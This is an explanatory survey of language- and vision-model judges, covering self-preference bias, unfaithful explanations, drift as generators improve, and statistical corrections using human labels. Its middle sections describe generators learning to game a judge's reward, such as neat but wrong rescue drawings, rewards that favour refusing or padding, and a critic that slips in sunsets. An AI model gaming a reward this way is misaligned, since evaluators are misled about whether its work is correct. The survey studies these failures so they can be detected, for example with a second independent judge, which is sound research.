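*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images and found that every model favoured its own output, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. It also compared models built on Qwen, and the judge favoured the related model in 9 of 12 pairings. By chance, this would happen in at least 9 of the 12 about 7% of the time, so the result is only modest evidence of family bias. Giving the judge reference answers significantly changed its self-preference in most cases.

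*Who Judges Matters* isolates family bias by never letting a judge score its own output. This matches FactJudge, which scores text from a larger Qwen model but none of its own. But *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, compared the failure rates that several judges gave to different models and found no strong tendency for judges to be more lenient toward models from their own families.

Self-preference should be easier to detect on factual tasks than on open-ended ones, such as those in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), because experts can establish which answers are correct. But the size of the bias on one kind of task does not reliably predict its size on another. *Play Favorites* warns that a judge's self-preference can differ even between the criteria it scores. FactJudge's self-preference could be measured by comparing how often it passes false statements from Qwen models with how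 often it passes equally false statements from other models.

### Whether written reasons explain the score

Many judges explain their scores, but the explanation may not describe what caused the score. A language model can write a sensible reason and still base the score on something it doesn't mention, such as length or drawing style.

In the anatomy test, Parthasarathy and colleagues asked prompted models to state the joint angles before deciding whether the body was possible. The angles were reasonable, so someone who read only those would have trusted the judges too much. GPT and Gemini gave the correct verdict only 46% of the time, and Claude 54%. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the models could estimate angles but not use them to reach a correct verdict.

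This also affects the causes listed in the *UniGenBench++* table. The people who sorted the disagreements relied partly on Gemini's explanations. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.84), but if an explanation didn't reflect the real reason for a verdict, they could have agreed on the wrong cause.

Changing the input is a better test of why a judge gave a score than reading its explanation. FactJudge gave the images in the choking answer 3 out of 10 and mentioned that the hands were on the breastbone. An evaluator could redraw the picture with the hands just above the belly button and change nothing else. If the hand position lowered the score, the new score should be much higher. If the score stays at 3, the explanation described the picture correctly, but the hand position did not determine the score.

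The evaluator should also change only the drawing style and keep the hands on the breastbone. If the score changes a lot, the style affected it, even though the explanation did not mention style.

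## New generators, new questions and training against the judge

Agreement figures describe a judge's performance on content from the generators that existed when researchers tested it. As better generators appear and users ask new questions, the content a judge scores starts to differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. This shift affected FactJudge from the start, because it was trained on the mistakes of models such as Anole and Show-o and then had to score output from GPT-5.

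### How long a trained judge stays accurate

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this ageing in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* with nine open generators from 2024 and early 2025. They gave the generators olympiad-style mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and grouped these models by how often a single attempt was right.

| Group | Generators | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
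| Weak | Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B | 17% to 26% |
| Strong | Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5 in two sizes (7B and 32B) | 42% to 50% |

They then paired right and wrong answers from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the right one. The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. The researchers trained each in three ways: imitation of correct example verdicts, direct preference optimization (DPO), and a combination of the two. DPO uses both correct and incorrect verdicts and makes the correct ones relatively more likely.

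Four accuracies describe each judge. The numbers below are invented, but their pattern follows the typical results on mathematics.

| Judge trained on | Accuracy on weak models' answers | Accuracy on strong models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak models' answers | 70 | 62 |
| Strong models' answers | 68 | 69 |

Singh and colleagues define four measures as differences between these cells:

- FutureProof is 62 − 70 = −8, the change when an old judge scores new generators.
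- RefreshAdvantage is 69 − 62 = 7, the gain on new generators from retraining the judge on their answers.
- BackCompatibility is 68 − 70 = −2, the change on old generators when the retrained judge replaces the old one.
- CompatibilityShift is 68 − 69 = −1, the difference between the retrained judge's accuracy on old and new generators.

On DeepScaleR, FutureProof was negative for every judge and training method, and RefreshAdvantage was always positive. RefreshAdvantage was small for judges trained by imitation and largest for those trained with DPO, at 4.3 points for Ministral-8B and 7.6 for Mistral-24B. The retrained judges were nearly as accurate as the old ones on weak models' answers, and some trained with DPO were more accurate. A developer can therefore usually replace an old judge with a retrained one and lose little accuracy.

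The old judges probably did worse on strong models' answers both because those answers differ from their training data and because they are harder to judge, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. If difficulty were the only cause, the retrained judges should have done better on the weak models' answers, but nearly all of them did worse. Each judge tended to do best on the kind of answer in its training data. The old judges' scores fell more on strong models' answers than the retrained judges' scores fell on weak models' answers, which suggests that difficulty also plays a part. In the invented example, if the mismatch with training data lowers both judges' scores equally, it accounts for 4.5 of the 8 points, and difficulty accounts for the other 3.5.

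Retraining a judge does not have to start from scratch. Singh and colleagues took three judges trained on weak models' answers and trained them further on strong models' answers. Two of the three became about as accurate on strong models' answers as judges trained only on those answers. The researchers tried this only with DPO and only on mathematics.

The researchers repeated the main experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields such as law and psychology, and found similar patterns. The judges always chose between two written answers. The study did not test images or scores for single answers, so FactJudge's performance could drop more or less than theirs did. Retraining FactJudge takes only about four hours, but experts would first have to score answers from the new generators.

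### Questions the judge has not seen

Singh and colleagues also compared how well judges did on new answers to training questions and on new answers to questions they had never seen. Nearly all did worse on the unseen questions. Mistral-24B, the largest judge, had the biggest drop, and judges trained by imitation usually had the smallest.

A judge may learn the solutions to its training questions and later recognise them in new answers. If so, new questions could affect FactJudge less, because its prompt includes a reference answer for those too. The judges in this study saw only the question and the two answers. Repeating the comparison with the correct solution added to their prompts would test this explanation.

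Earlier fine-tuned judges had the problem more severely. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on one another's test sets. Prometheus, which was trained to score single answers, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores on its own test set, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. But when it compared two answers from JudgeLM's test set, it gave the right verdict only 25% of the time.

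These judges were also poor at finding factual errors. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a set of true and false answers, Prometheus was right 48% of the time and another judge, Auto-J, 58%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4. Rewriting the instructions to ask about facts made almost no difference, which suggests that the judges had largely stopped following instructions. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had turned them into task-specific classifiers. As evidence, they trained a conventional classifier on JudgeLM's data, and it was 81.3% accurate on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for JudgeLM itself.

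All four judges used base models from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how judges built on current models would perform. But using a judge outside its training format is still risky. FactJudge was trained on four kinds of task, and it might give a confident but meaningless score to an illustrated answer of a fifth kind, such as an annotated map.

### What happened to GenEval

GenEval, a widely used image benchmark, shows how several years of new generators can affect a fixed judge. Its 553 prompts are simple requests such as "a photo of a blue carrot". An object detector checks for the requested objects, and CLIP identifies their colours. At release, the two together agreed with people on 83% of images.

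Kamath and colleagues audited GenEval with eight generators released over about three years. Three people judged every image, producing 23,226 annotations. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for seven of the generators, in order of release within each group.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
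| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. As a result, GenEval ranked Gemini behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people ranked it first. GenEval also overstated the room left for improvement. When the generators received more detailed versions of the prompts, people passed 96.7% of Gemini's images, but GenEval passed only 82.1%.

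A growing gap doesn't prove that the detector became less accurate on each image. Suppose it always passed 80% of correct images and rejected 81% of incorrect ones. It would then pass

0.80 × 42.5 + 0.19 × 57.5 = 44.9%

of the images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and

0.80 × 93.1 + 0.19 × 6.9 = 75.8%

of Gemini's. Both results are close to GenEval's actual scores. With the older generator, wrongly passed images made up for wrongly rejected ones. Gemini made so few incorrect images that almost nothing was left to offset the wrong rejections.

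Constant error rates don't fully explain the GenEval scores, however. They would put Qwen-Image at 75.4% and Bagel at 72.5%, about six points below their actual scores. The detector therefore seems to have underrated Gemini's images relative to those of its closest competitors. In a benchmark that ranks generators, such uneven errors are a more serious fault than constant ones.

A later check supports the finding that GenEval rejects many correct images. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-judge 227 of their own generated images that GenEval had rejected. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 (84%) met the prompt, including some in which GenEval had reported a carrot, a toothbrush or a teddy bear missing.

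The results by category imply a total of about 2,200 images. Accepting the 190 would raise the pass rate from roughly 90% to 98%. The 98% figure is probably a little too high, because Mun and colleagues did not recheck the images that GenEval had passed, some of which may have been wrong. GPT-5.5 also makes errors as a judge.

### Do language-model judges drift too?

GenEval's detector was trained on COCO, a collection of photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It failed to recognise a dining table generated by Bagel. A vision-language model is less likely to make this mistake because it was trained on a much wider range of images. But those images also existed before its release, so it may still misjudge images from newer generators.

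Kamath and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). Each model judged whether images from the eight generators matched their prompts. The researchers measured how often a correct image scored higher than an incorrect one, so a change in the share of correct images could not produce the kind of gap seen with GenEval.

With VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. The drop was smaller with Soft-TIFA, which asks about each element separately. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a change in how images look matters less when a question covers only one object or relation, but they warn that Soft-TIFA may also drift over a longer period.

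The evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only 2.5% of the images from the oldest generator were fully correct, so its result depends on very few correct images. The newer generators' mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot.

FactJudge is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, so its base model was not trained on images from generators released after September 2025. Its image score is a single overall rating, which may become unreliable sooner than FactVerse's separate questions about the image. If the two scores disagree more for newer generators, a decline in FactJudge's accuracy is one possible cause.

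### How training on a score also rewards its errors

The generators discussed so far had no connection to the judge, but a developer can also use the judge's score as a reward in training. The generator produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. FactJudge is an obvious candidate because it is small enough to run on every answer.

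Suppose a generator draws 100 pictures of a choking rescue. Fifty are correct, but the judge rejects one in ten of these. Forty contain an obvious mistake, and the judge rejects all of them. The other ten show the hands in the wrong place, but in a neat textbook style that the judge always passes. Each round of training makes each kind of picture more or less common in proportion to how often it passes.

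| Rounds of training | Pictures the judge passes | Pictures that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% |
| 1 | 92% | 82% |
| 10 | 94% | 64% |
| 20 | 96% | 38% |

The first round helps a lot by removing the obvious mistakes. The pictures that remain are either correct or neat but wrong, and the judge sometimes rejects the correct ones but never the neat, wrong ones. Further training therefore makes the wrong pictures more common. The judge's pass rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would not know when to stop.

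In real training, developers usually limit how far the generator can move from its starting point, and the generator's mistakes don't fall into two clear groups. But the basic problem remains, because training cannot separate the part of a score that reflects accuracy from the part that reflects the judge's errors.

FactVerse's overall score would be easier to exploit than FactJudge's ratings alone. A generator could raise its text score by mentioning the key terms in the reference answer, regardless of what it said about them, and could raise its format score by producing the right number of pictures.

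### Revising an answer on the judge's advice

A judge's written comments can also do harm without any training if a system uses them to revise its answers. Lim and colleagues use FAGER to revise images. It turns the factual errors it finds into editing instructions, or has a new image generated when the main subject is wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tested revision on factual questions, arithmetic problems and IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Gemini, prompted to act as a judge, commented on each answer, and the model that wrote the answer revised it once. Some judges did not see the material needed to check the answer, which was the task itself for IFEval and arithmetic and the source for the factual questions.

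| | Instructions: requirements met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only told to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the answer key or checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On the instructions, comments from a judge that had not seen the task were worse than no comments. When models were only told to revise, they fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. With the judge's comments, they fixed 90 and broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else.

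On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73% after one round of the process and to 68% after three. Acting on only the most serious problem the judge flagged reduced the loss by about 60%.

Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder case, because few deployed judges are shown nothing of the task. The judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and wording, which resembles a system whose rules are in a separate prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points.

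On the factual questions, which are closest to FactJudge's work, the judge without the source did no measurable harm beyond that caused by asking for a revision. With the source, Gemini barely helped as the judge, but Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the share of correct answers by about 16 points. A judge therefore has to make accurate complaints as well as have the right material.

Simply asking for a revision had very different effects on the three tasks. It helped with the instructions, perhaps because the model could reread them and check its work. On arithmetic, the model made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. Kumar and colleagues think the model has nothing new to consult once a solution is finished, so it treats the request as a sign of an error.

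### When factuality rewards work

Training on a judge can make a generator more accurate. Xie and colleagues used FenCE, their fine-tuned checker, to train Llama3-8B-chat to write short biographies:

1. The generator writes several answers to each prompt.
2. FenCE checks every claim against documents from a search engine and other sources.
3. If a claim is false, the generator corrects it using FenCE's explanation. If the generator doesn't seem to know the fact, it deletes the claim instead.
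4. FenCE scores all the original and revised answers by their share of true claims.
5. The generator trains on the best answers, and then on pairs of better and worse ones.

The deletions in step 3 matter because training a model to state facts it has barely learned can teach it to guess. Before training, 51.0% of the generator's claims in test biographies were true. Training with every false claim corrected raised this to 64.4%, and the full method, which includes the deletions, raised it to 65.4%.

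After training, the average answer had more true claims (20.4, up from 17.8) and fewer false ones (10.8, down from 17.2), so the generator did not raise its share of true claims just by writing less. The test used the same search tools as the training, which may have favoured the method. But the model also improved from 58.9% to 67.1% on TruthfulQA, where a separate evaluator scored answers for being both truthful and informative.

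Other methods have done less well in independent tests. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five factuality-training methods, three of which use reinforcement learning. None fully matched its published results. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested it on four datasets. Apart from two results on long answers, no method significantly improved on the original model. Two methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, by about 18 and 25 points.

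The rewards help explain why. One method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, it can expect

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

points from answering. This is more than 1 only if p is above two-thirds, so the reward favours silence on any harder question. The published KnowRL model declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Its reported score rose anyway because the measure leaves out refusals.

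FactGRPO, which trains models to write long answers, has the opposite problem. The main part of its reward is S/(1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so longer answers score higher at the same accuracy. When 80% of the claims are supported, an answer with 10 claims gets 0.73 and one with 50 gets 0.78. The reward also counts supported claims that are irrelevant to the question, and 36% of the model's biographies contained such claims. A third method, FAITH, rewarded short answers that matched part of a reference, and its model ended up replying to requests for long answers with a single word.

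In these cases, the judge may have labelled every claim correctly. The fault was in how the reward combined the labels, so a more accurate judge would not have fixed it.

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues is limited because they ran FactGRPO for only a tenth of its published training and trained small adapters instead of the whole model. FenCE was not one of the five methods. FenCE's results are still encouraging, particularly because the number of true claims rose, but the test did not check whether the additional claims were relevant.

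### Rewards for images

Image generators have similar trade-offs. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but a separate measure of how well the images followed their prompts fell by about 14%.

That separate measure is a checklist of yes-or-no questions that a vision-language model answers. Some questions depend on others, so if an image has no dog, a question about the dog's colour automatically gets a "no". The judge's answers matched a human annotator's 92% of the time.

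Ban and colleagues then trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with this checklist as a reward, alone or together with a preference model called PickScore.

| Reward | Change in prompt-following | Change in PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore only | −1.1% | Rose |
| Checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
| Both | +10.5% | +3.5% |

To combine the rewards, they took each reward's scores for images from the same prompt, subtracted the average and divided by the standard deviation, then added the results. Without this scaling, the reward with the larger spread would have dominated the sum, much as one part of FactVerse's synergy score can outweigh the other.

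The checklist measures agreement with the prompt, not factual accuracy, and most of the reported gains are measured with the same scores used in training. The conflict between the rewards is still relevant to FactJudge. A reward for attractive pictures that match their prompts does not penalize a generator for placing a rescuer's hands on the breastbone. Adding FactJudge's score would, provided that the score reliably depended on their position.

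### Checking with a second judge

Developers can look for this kind of gaming by scoring the generator's outputs with a second judge that is not used in training. If the training judge's scores rise and the second judge's do not, the generator has probably learned to exploit the training judge's errors.

In the example of the rescue pictures, suppose a second judge passes 90% of correct pictures and half of the neat but wrong ones. Its pass rate would fall from 83% after the first round to 65% after the twentieth, while the training judge's rose from 92% to 96%. But if the second judge also passed every neat picture, the two judges would agree in every round. The check works only if the judges make different mistakes, so a model from another family is better than a larger version of the same one. The second judge also stops being independent if developers use its scores to choose which version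 of the generator to keep.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge to study image generators that learn from a critic. When an image was wrong, the critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote an improved prompt, and the generator learned to draw what that prompt described. To see what else the generator learned, the researchers told the critic to add warm sunset light to every scene. With two standard training methods, the share of images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to over 80%, though users' prompts did not ask for them.

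The main score in this study came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model from the same family as the critic. Li and colleagues therefore also scored the images with InternVL3.5-38B, a model from a different family, and used it to count the sunsets. The sunset count was important because a judge that only checks whether an image contains four monkeys won't report the lighting. A second judge may need different questions as well as a different model.

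To solve this, they wrote two versions of the critic's prompt that differed only in the error, such as "four brown monkeys" and "three brown monkeys" in the same sunset scene. The generator learned only from the difference between them. This kept sunsets below 4% in the same test and still improved how well images followed their prompts.

A gain that a second judge confirms may still not extend to other prompts or to human preferences. The EPIC system of Mun and colleagues generates or edits an image until it passes a set of automatic checks, up to a limit of 32 attempts. On GenEval 2, this raised the Soft-TIFA score, which those checks did not use, from 34% to 71%. On 600 more natural prompts from *UniGenBench++*, the score rose only from 81% to 83%, which was not statistically significant. In a blinded study with a third set of prompts, people did not significantly prefer EPIC's images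 to those of any other method, either for quality or for following the prompt.

The difference is probably because EPIC's checks were designed for requirements like those in GenEval 2, such as counts and positions. A developer who trained a generator on FactJudge's scores could see a similar result, with large gains on FactVerse that mostly disappear on other questions. Testing for this would require a second judge and new questions from outside FactVerse.

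## Measuring and correcting a judge's errors before relying on it

An evaluator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of error can correct the overall pass rate without changing individual verdicts. Measuring those errors requires human labels, and much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about making the best use of a few hundred labels.

### The corrected pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 600 of 1,000 answers. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.75, so it passes 90% of the correct answers and, by mistake, 25% of the wrong ones. If θ is the share of answers that are really correct, then

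observed pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here θ = (0.60 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.35/0.65, or about 0.54. Out of 1,000 answers, then, about 538 are correct. The judge passes about 485 of those and 115 of the 462 wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches its 60% pass rate.

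Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The judge multiplies the real difference in accuracy between two generators by J. If one generator is right 50% of the time and another 90%, this judge passes 57.5% and 83.5% of their answers, so a 40-point gap appears as 26 points. The raw pass rate overstates the accuracy of generators that are right less than about 71% of the time and understates the accuracy of better ones.

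### Uncertainty in the error rates

The two error rates come from answers that people have labelled, so they are estimates too. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n answers, s₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ wrong answers, and s₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ correct ones. Dividing by J² multiplies the variance by 2.4 at J = 0.65 and by 100 at J = 0.1, so a weak judge gives a much less precise estimate.

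With 1,000 judged answers and 100 human labels of each kind, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0.45 to 0.63. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the best estimate of 0.54. Judging a million answers would narrow the interval only to 0.46 to 0.62, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and estimated its error rates from a random tenth of the votes. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. A model that wins half its comparisons would get an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

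They say about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. But in that example the observed pass rate is 0.3 and the specificity is 0.7, so the corrected rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. The judge with a corrected rate of 0.54 would need about 480 labels for the same width.

For a single generator, the human labels alone may give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. If people labelled 200 random answers and reported the share that were correct, the interval would be 0.47 to 0.61, narrower than the corrected judge can achieve with a million verdicts. Lee and colleagues found that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise. Even at 90%, it is more precise only for generators that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

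None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Factual judging with a reference answer can also be easy enough for a judge to meet it. By the same formula, using the GPT-4o judge of Korean fire-safety answers, which has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, would reduce the number of human labels needed by about a quarter compared with human labeling alone.

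### When the error rates differ between generators

The correction formula is useful mainly because an evaluator can measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for every generator. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every generator's outputs.

Suppose two generators are both right half the time, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 on both. Its specificity is 0.75 on the plain generator's answers but 0.60 on the other's, because the other writes more fluently. The judge passes 57.5% of the plain generator's answers and 65% of the fluent one's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the plain generator gives 50% and 61.5%, which widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 11.5.

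The shared correction could not have removed the lead, because it keeps the generators in the same order, as any linear rescaling does. If the judge's error rates are the same for every generator, the raw pass rates already rank the generators correctly, apart from chance. If the error rates differ, the raw ranking may be wrong, and the shared correction would then keep the wrong order and widen the gap between the generators.

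Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real answers to MMLU-Pro questions. The table gives Gemma 3 12B's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5 7B's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
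| Correction with shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction with separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen when it was actually about 5 points ahead, and the interval was far from the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but with a J as low as Gemma's, the interval became too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference, explained below, correctly put Gemma ahead but got the size of the lead wrong.

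Fiedler recommends measuring J for each generator and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still produced a confident lead for the wrong model. When two generators are nearly tied, passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a shared correction is safe.

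A published comparison should therefore state whether its scores are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and whether those labels covered outputs from every generator. Fiedler also asks for the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals. Shan and colleagues published neither for FactJudge, so nobody can apply the formula to FactVerse's results. Error rates measured on older generators are a poor substitute, since the judge's error rates can be different on newer ones.

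### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two ingredients, many judge scores and a few human labels, but doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge is off on average in a random sample and subtracts that from the judge's overall result:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled answers)

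Suppose the judge again passes 60% of all answers. People label a random sample of 200 and pass 112, or 56%. The judge passes 123 of the same 200, or 61.5%. The corrected estimate is 0.60 + (0.56 − 0.615) = 0.545.

People passed 56% of the sample, but the estimate is lower because the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the whole set. The sample probably had a slightly higher share of correct answers than the whole set, and the method adjusts for this.

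A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)

Setting λ = 1 gives the formula above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. When there are far more judged than labelled answers, the best λ is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)], which is 0.67 in the example and gives an estimate of 0.55. If the judge guesses at random, J and λ are both zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The correction formula, in contrast, divides by J and so magnifies the noise from a bad judge.

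The next table compares the methods for the example judge with 200 human labels and an unlimited number of judged answers.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±0.077 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.069 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.056 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.052 |

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the content being evaluated. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older set in which 75% of answers were correct. The same judge would pass 73.75% of that set, so it would understate the share of correct answers there by only 1.25 points. Prediction-powered inference would then adjust the observed 0.60 to 0.61, while the correction formula would still give 0.54. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason. Which method is safer depends on whether the share of correct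 answers or the judge's behaviour is more likely to have changed. Labelling a new sample of each generator's answers protects against both changes.

Prediction-powered inference also works for graded scores. If FactJudge gave a generator's images an average of 62 out of 100, and experts scored a random sample of them 5 points lower on average than FactJudge did, the estimate would be 57.

### How many labels a judge can save

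In the example, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as about 355 human labels alone, a 44% reduction in the labels needed. The reduction depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, and it gets smaller as generators improve.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can cut the number of labels by more than half. For example, if the model is right 90% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the saving is 39%. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

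The limit matters most to people evaluating the best available models, since they have no better model to use as a judge. A factual judge does better when it has a source or reference answer, because checking an answer against a reference is usually easier than producing one. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would cut the number of labels needed for the 54% generator by about 80%.

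The number of human labels needed depends on the decision being made. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections with people labelling between 5% and 40% of the items, and never fewer than 15. With 15 labels, even the best method in the table would give a margin of roughly ±0.19, which could be enough to identify a very poor generator but not much else.

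*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates on a small labelled set and builds them into a statistical test that limits the chance of a false positive. This suits a developer who needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a generator meets a required standard. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version in which the error rates can differ between groups of outputs. For example, FactJudge could be much better at judging data questions than rescue procedures, and a single pair of error rates would not show this difference.

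For FactVerse, 200 expert labels for each of the ten ranked systems would total 2,000, a quarter as many as the expert-checked examples in FactJudge's training data. This would be enough to find large biases but not to confirm small differences between systems. GPT-5, for example, leads the Gemini agent by 0.8 points. If the difference between FactVerse's score and an expert's had a standard deviation of 15 points, confirming that lead would take about 2,700 labels per system.

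### Sending uncertain answers to people

These corrections fix only an average, and a publisher of first-aid guides also needs to know which of the 600 passed answers are the 115 wrong ones. One remedy is to accept the judge's verdicts where its confidence is high and send the remaining cases to people.

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the judge gives to its verdict. Huang and colleagues used entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens:

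entropy = −Σ p log p

They averaged the entropy over all the tokens in the judge's output. A token with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options has an entropy of 0.20, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.67. They also tried subtracting the base model's entropy to isolate the confidence that came from fine-tuning, but this made little difference on average.

Verdicts that the measure rated as more confident were more often correct. On one test set, the fine-tuned judge JudgeLM was right on 78% of the half it was more confident about, compared with 68% of a random half. Huang and colleagues then sent the less confident half to GPT-4, which raised average accuracy over four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%. This was close to the 78.9% GPT-4 achieved alone at twice the cost. They suggest sending such cases to people instead, but did not test this.

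The method in *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the user choose a level of agreement with people, then picks a confidence cut-off that guarantees it. Roughly, the evaluator takes a labelled set, counts the judge's errors above a cut-off, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If the judge is wrong on 8 of 200 answers above the cut-off, the observed error rate is 4%, but the 95% upper limit is about 7%. The evaluator can therefore promise 93% agreement rather than the observed 96%. An evaluator who tries several cut-offs also has to adjust the limit to account for that.

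In their system, a cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to stronger models. They tested it on a part of Chatbot Arena where GPT-4, judging every case, almost never reached 80% agreement with people. The system guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of the cases, even when it included models as small as Mistral-7B. The rest would go to people.

A guarantee of 80% is far too low for first aid, and stricter guarantees require many labels. To guarantee 99% with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 299 labelled answers above the cut-off with no errors. The guarantee also applies only to content like the labelled set. It holds only on average over all verdicts, so a publisher should calculate the error limit from the passed answers alone, which bounds the share of published answers that are wrong.

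Escalating uncertain verdicts to people cannot catch errors that the judge makes confidently. A neat textbook drawing with the hands in the wrong place might get a very high score and never reach a person. Evaluators can look for such errors by having people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts. They also need this sample to correct for the judge's errors, because the escalated answers are unusually hard and using them alone would overstate its error rates.

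### What a second judge adds

Adding another model is cheaper than adding people. *TRACE-Bench*, by Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark for images that combine elements from several reference images, such as a car from one and a floral pattern from another. People and four prompted models answered the same yes-or-no questions about 400 generated images. The last two columns compare the models' scores for each requirement with the scores people gave.

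| Judge | Agreement with people | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
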